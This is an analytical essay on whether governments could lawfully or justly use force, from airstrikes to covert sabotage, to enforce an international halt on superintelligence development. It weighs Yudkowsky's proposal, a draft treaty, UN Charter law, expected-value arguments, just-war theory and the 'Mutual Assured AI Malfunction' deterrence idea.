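Governments that agreed to a halt would have to decide what to do about a country that refused to join or secretly cheated. In a March 2023 article for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, the members should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted allied nuclear powers to make clear that they would run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

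### What Yudkowsky meant

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the likelihood that his own plan would start a nuclear war. Two days after his article was published, he explained that he had never proposed nuclear strikes and still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He meant a conventional strike on the data center, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. Vice's headline was fairly accurate about his priorities, since his article ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, but the nuclear risk he accepted was retaliation by the other side.

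He was so explicit because, he argued, if the United States, Britain and China came to believe that a large Russian data center might kill everyone, they would attack it whatever Russia threatened, and Russia should know that in advance. In his view, both world wars began partly because governments had not made clear what they would fight over. He thought the allies should make their intentions plain even if they were wrong about the danger. He admitted that attacking a country that had never signed the agreement would be extraordinary, and he didn't expect any government to adopt the plan.

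In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares expect force to be rarely necessary. They think that leaders who understood the danger would want to join a ban, because building a superintelligence would be suicide. Some leaders might see the odds differently, for instance as a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept limited military action against such leaders, and even war if the other country escalated.

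### Force under the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues wrote this idea into a draft treaty. Article XII makes military action a last resort, but in an emergency a member could skip sanctions and attack at once. Any member could act alone if it had credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the treaty, was trying to build a superintelligence. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A country that withdrew from the treaty could still become a target.

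Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave such threats unspoken. They state the threats openly because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the rules, and because written limits may prevent abuse. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the treaty as a way to avoid war, since frightened governments might attack one another if they had no inspections or procedure for settling disputes.

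Under Article XII, the United States or China could apparently block the Executive Council from finding that its own attack broke the rules, just as either could block an inspection. An earlier version on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, avoids this by having a fifteen-member council review attacks and decide by majority. But it also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. Dozens of existing models exceed the main limit, so a member could claim grounds for attacking a company that had trained something no more dangerous than a chatbot people already use. The attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacking country would be the first to judge whether it was.

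### What international law allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. The two main exceptions are force authorized by the Security Council against a threat to peace and self-defense under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 and argue that self-defense against a superintelligence may have to come before any attack. Many lawyers accept self-defense shortly before an attack. But the usual standard, from a dispute between the United States and Britain over a ship destroyed in 1837, requires a threat so immediate that it leaves no time for deliberation, and a data center under construction doesn't meet it.

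A treaty can't change this for countries that don't join it, because a treaty can't bind a state without its consent, and the UN Charter overrides any conflicting treaty. One commenter on the TIME article knew of no treaty that authorizes force against a non-member unless the non-member attacks first. The legal case for force is stronger against a member that has agreed to the rule in advance. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. But lawyers disagree about how far a state can consent in advance to an attack on itself, and a state that withdraws would say it no longer consents.

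Security Council authorization is the clearest legal basis for using force against a country outside the halt. If the United States and China led the halt, the other three permanent members, Russia, Britain and France, would each still have to agree or abstain. Because each permanent member has a veto, the Council could never authorize force against any of them, including the United States and China, the two countries most able to build a superintelligence.

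The best-known precedent is Israel's air strike in June 1981 on Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed Iraq would use to make bombs. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter. Yudkowsky cites Osirak as a precedent for striking a country outside an agreement. The commenter who knew of no such treaty thought Israel had made the right decision, but replied that an unlawful attack can't show that another would be lawful.

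### Why halt advocates reject private violence

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky rejected violence by individuals and wrote that the leaders of the movement against extinction from AI were all begging their supporters not to be violent. He wants Altman to have nothing to fear except predictable laws that apply to everyone.

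Yudkowsky draws a moral distinction between force that people can predict and avoid and force that they can't. Someone who obeys a law against building superintelligence knows the police will leave him alone, but nobody can know what a stranger with a grievance will do. For readers who think that preventing extinction would excuse anything, Yudkowsky also argues that violence against an executive, a researcher or a company could not prevent the catastrophe, because other people would take over the work and other companies would buy the chips. He says that a ban has to work everywhere, so stopping 5% of AI research would only delay the same outcome slightly, and that violence would lose the movement public sympathy. One commenter on his post, who had reviewed research on protests, was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do.

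This reasoning holds however high the estimate of catastrophe is, because an act that doesn't reduce the risk is no more justified at 99% than at 1%. But the same reasoning counts against some strikes by states. If no halt is in force, a government that bombs one rival's data center leaves every other developer working. And if it announced no rule beforehand, its attack fails Yudkowsky's own test, because the people attacked could not have predicted or avoided it.

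### The expected-value case for a strike

The best case for a strike therefore assumes that a halt is already working and that one project threatens it. In an invented example, a government puts the chance that the project will kill everyone at 90%, and a strike has a 10% chance of preventing that. The strike reduces extinction risk by 9 percentage points. If it also has a 5% chance of starting a war that kills 30% of humanity, the expected loss is 1.5% of humanity, which leaves a net gain of 7.5 points. If the government instead puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the strike reduces the risk by only 1 point, so it does more harm than good.

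In general, a strike is worthwhile on these terms when

P × q > w × L

where P is the chance that the target would cause the catastrophe, q the chance that the strike prevents it, w the chance that it starts a war, and L the share of humanity that the war would kill. With the figures above, the break-even value of P is 0.05 × 0.3 / 0.1, or 15%. So the argument doesn't need near-certainty, and someone with Irving's estimate of about 50% could accept it too. One reader of the TIME article thought almost everyone would call the plan deranged at a risk of 1% and support it at 50% or more.

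The break-even point depends heavily on the other three figures. Thirty percent of humanity is a reasonable guess for the death toll of a medium-sized nuclear war. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. At 5 billion deaths, or about 60% of humanity, the break-even estimate doubles to 30%. The table keeps the war's death toll at 30% of humanity and varies the target.

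| Target | Chance that a strike prevents the catastrophe | Chance of a war | Worthwhile only if P is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small state with no powerful ally | 10% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Small state that a nuclear power might defend | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Nuclear great power | 5% | 30% | No value is high enough |

A strike on a great power isn't justified even if the catastrophe is certain, because it removes at most 5 points of risk and adds 9. Yudkowsky's example of a nuclear-armed target is North Korea, which he says has about 50 bombs. He doubts that it would use them over a data center, because retaliation would destroy the country. He is probably right about North Korea, but Russia, China and the United States could each destroy any attacker. A strike therefore looks best against countries that have few chips and no obvious way to build a superintelligence on their own.

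Counting future generations favors the strike, as it favors a longer halt. But the calculation ignores that a war over AI would make countries less willing to cooperate afterwards, and that the halt might collapse during the fighting.

### What the 90% refers to

A very high catastrophe estimate usually refers to superintelligence in general, while P in the formula is the probability of catastrophe from one building. Suppose superintelligence would cause a catastrophe with 90% probability, but this project has only a one-in-five chance of producing one. Then P is 18%, and the strike's gain of 1.8 points is barely more than the 1.5-point harm of a war. If the project's chance is one in ten, the gain is smaller than the harm and the strike is a mistake.

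No outsider can check either number. Lawfare's review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares calls its central thesis unproven and argues that the risk depends on several open questions. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar complaint, though the three writers' company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs with AI and has an interest in the answer. An unproven danger can still be real, but nobody can measure how close a half-trained model is to killing everyone the way inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. Governments have misjudged even measurable dangers, as in 2003, when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that it no longer had.

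Such errors matter more when every government follows the same rule. Suppose governments, each acting on its own estimate, carry out ten strikes, and only one hits a project that would have caused a catastrophe. If each strike has a 5% chance of starting the big war, there is a 40% chance that at least one does, for an expected loss of about 12 points. The one strike on a real threat has a 10% chance of success, for an expected gain of only 10 points. Yudkowsky argues that governments should make their intentions clear even if they are wrong about AI. Doing so may well reduce misunderstandings, but it would not stop a government from attacking over a danger that doesn't exist.

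### Delay or prevention?

Yudkowsky thinks that without the Osirak strike, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Historians dispute this. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources and interviews, concluded in 2011 that the attack triggered a weapons program where none had existed. Iraq's scientists had lacked direction, and after the attack Saddam Hussein gave them money and a secret mission. The program ended because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to admit inspectors.

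Other attacks had different results. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran soon replaced them. Early American estimates of how long the June 2025 strikes would delay Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to two years. Within two weeks of the American attack, Iran suspended cooperation with UN inspectors, so outsiders could see less of what remained.

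Force could be more or less effective against AI than in these cases, depending on when it is used. A model with a trillion weights fits on a portable drive, so bombing a data center after training has finished may destroy nothing important. The chips are much harder to replace. If a treaty had cut the country off from the few factories that make them, a strike before or during training could set it back by years, perhaps by longer than the attacks on Iran did.

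A delay helps only if safety work reduces the risk in the meantime. Suppose a strike is certain to delay a project by two years, and the risk of catastrophe is 90%. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the delay lowers the risk by about 17 percentage points. If it removes 1% a year, the delay lowers the risk by only 1.8 points, and the risk of war cancels nearly all of that. People with very high estimates often expect slow progress on alignment, so by their own assumptions a delay alone reduces the risk little. They can justify a strike more easily if it prevents the collapse of a halt that then lasts for decades.

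### Could such a war be just?

Just-war theory usually requires a just cause, a legitimate authority, a reasonable chance of success, force as a last resort, and harm in proportion to the good achieved. Most writers in this tradition are far more willing to allow pre-emptive war, against an attack that is about to happen, than preventive war, which is against a danger that may develop later and would include nearly all strikes on data centers.

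The philosopher Michael Walzer would allow a state to strike first if its opponent has shown an intent to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. Only the last condition usually holds for an AI developer, which means no harm and may sincerely believe its system will help everyone. Walzer wrote in 2002 that people could see Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as pre-emptive in a sense because, although Iraq's threat wasn't imminent, only an immediate attack made sense. The same reasoning might apply in the last weeks before a dangerous model finished training, if anyone could identify those weeks.

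Jeff McMahan, another philosopher, puts less weight on intent. He argues that people can lose the right not to be attacked if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, even if they mean no harm. An executive who knowingly risks everyone's life might lose that right, but it is much harder to argue that a night-shift electrician does, and the people who live nearby have done nothing to lose it. Striking when the building is nearly empty would partly answer this objection, but it would not address the millions who might die in a war.

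In 2004, David Luban worried less about any single preventive war than about a general rule permitting such wars, because the rule would make them more common. The UN panel that reviewed collective security that year reached a similar conclusion about states that act without the Security Council: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." A government that feared permanent defeat by a rival's obedient superintelligence, or that wanted an excuse to attack, could make nearly the same calculation as one that feared extinction.

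The best reply to this objection is a treaty, because its members would agree beforehand on what counts as a violation. Some readers of the TIME article doubted that attacking a country that had never signed could count as enforcing a treaty. The reply is much stronger if most of the world has joined and the Security Council has approved, but the most likely targets would be the countries that had refused to join.

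### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a way to hold back superintelligence without a treaty. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, no great power makes a dash for superintelligence because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project. They say they are describing a standoff that may soon exist, since states already have cyberweapons and a strong motive to use them, and are not advocating attacks.

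*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how a state would try to hold back its rivals' AI development, starting with covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on the facilities. Since every power would be doing this to the others, all of them would slow down together.

Unlike a treaty that rests on fear of extinction, MAIM can restrain a government that doesn't believe in the danger. In the earlier example of a race, cheating was worth 90 to a country that put the risk of extinction at 10%, and a mutual halt was worth 60. Suppose sabotage would leave a cheater with 40. Cheating is then worth less than the halt once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 60%. For a country that put the risk at 30%, the threshold would be one in three.

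Sixty percent would be hard to achieve. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI researchers, this kind of deterrence requires visible red lines that everyone understands, and rivals able and willing to ruin a project. Governments may be too slow to develop the methods, and it is unclear whether they could sabotage the same project repeatedly. A large training run is a relatively easy target, but agents that improve AI methods through thousands of short experiments, like the ones Chen and colleagues used for alignment research, would be much harder to sabotage.

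The regime also requires AI companies' security to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for a rival state to watch the work and break in. Companies have good reason to exceed that level, especially after a year of break-ins. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very hard to sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

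In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, also questioned the comparison with the Cold War. Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to retaliate for an attack that has already happened, and each side can see a missile launch. MAIM requires a state to attack first over something that hasn't happened yet, based on intelligence about a rival's software, and then to risk retaliation. A leader who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5% may well decide not to attack, and a rival who expects that will continue developing AI.

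These threats also have legal problems, because the UN Charter forbids threatening force as well as using it, though covert sabotage that does little physical damage may not count as a use of force. A standoff also has no inspectors and no agreed way to end. A government that wanted to resume development under a treaty could submit evidence that its system was safe, but under MAIM it would have to persuade rivals who were trying to break into its computers. Those rivals might want to stop an aligned superintelligence even more than a misaligned one.
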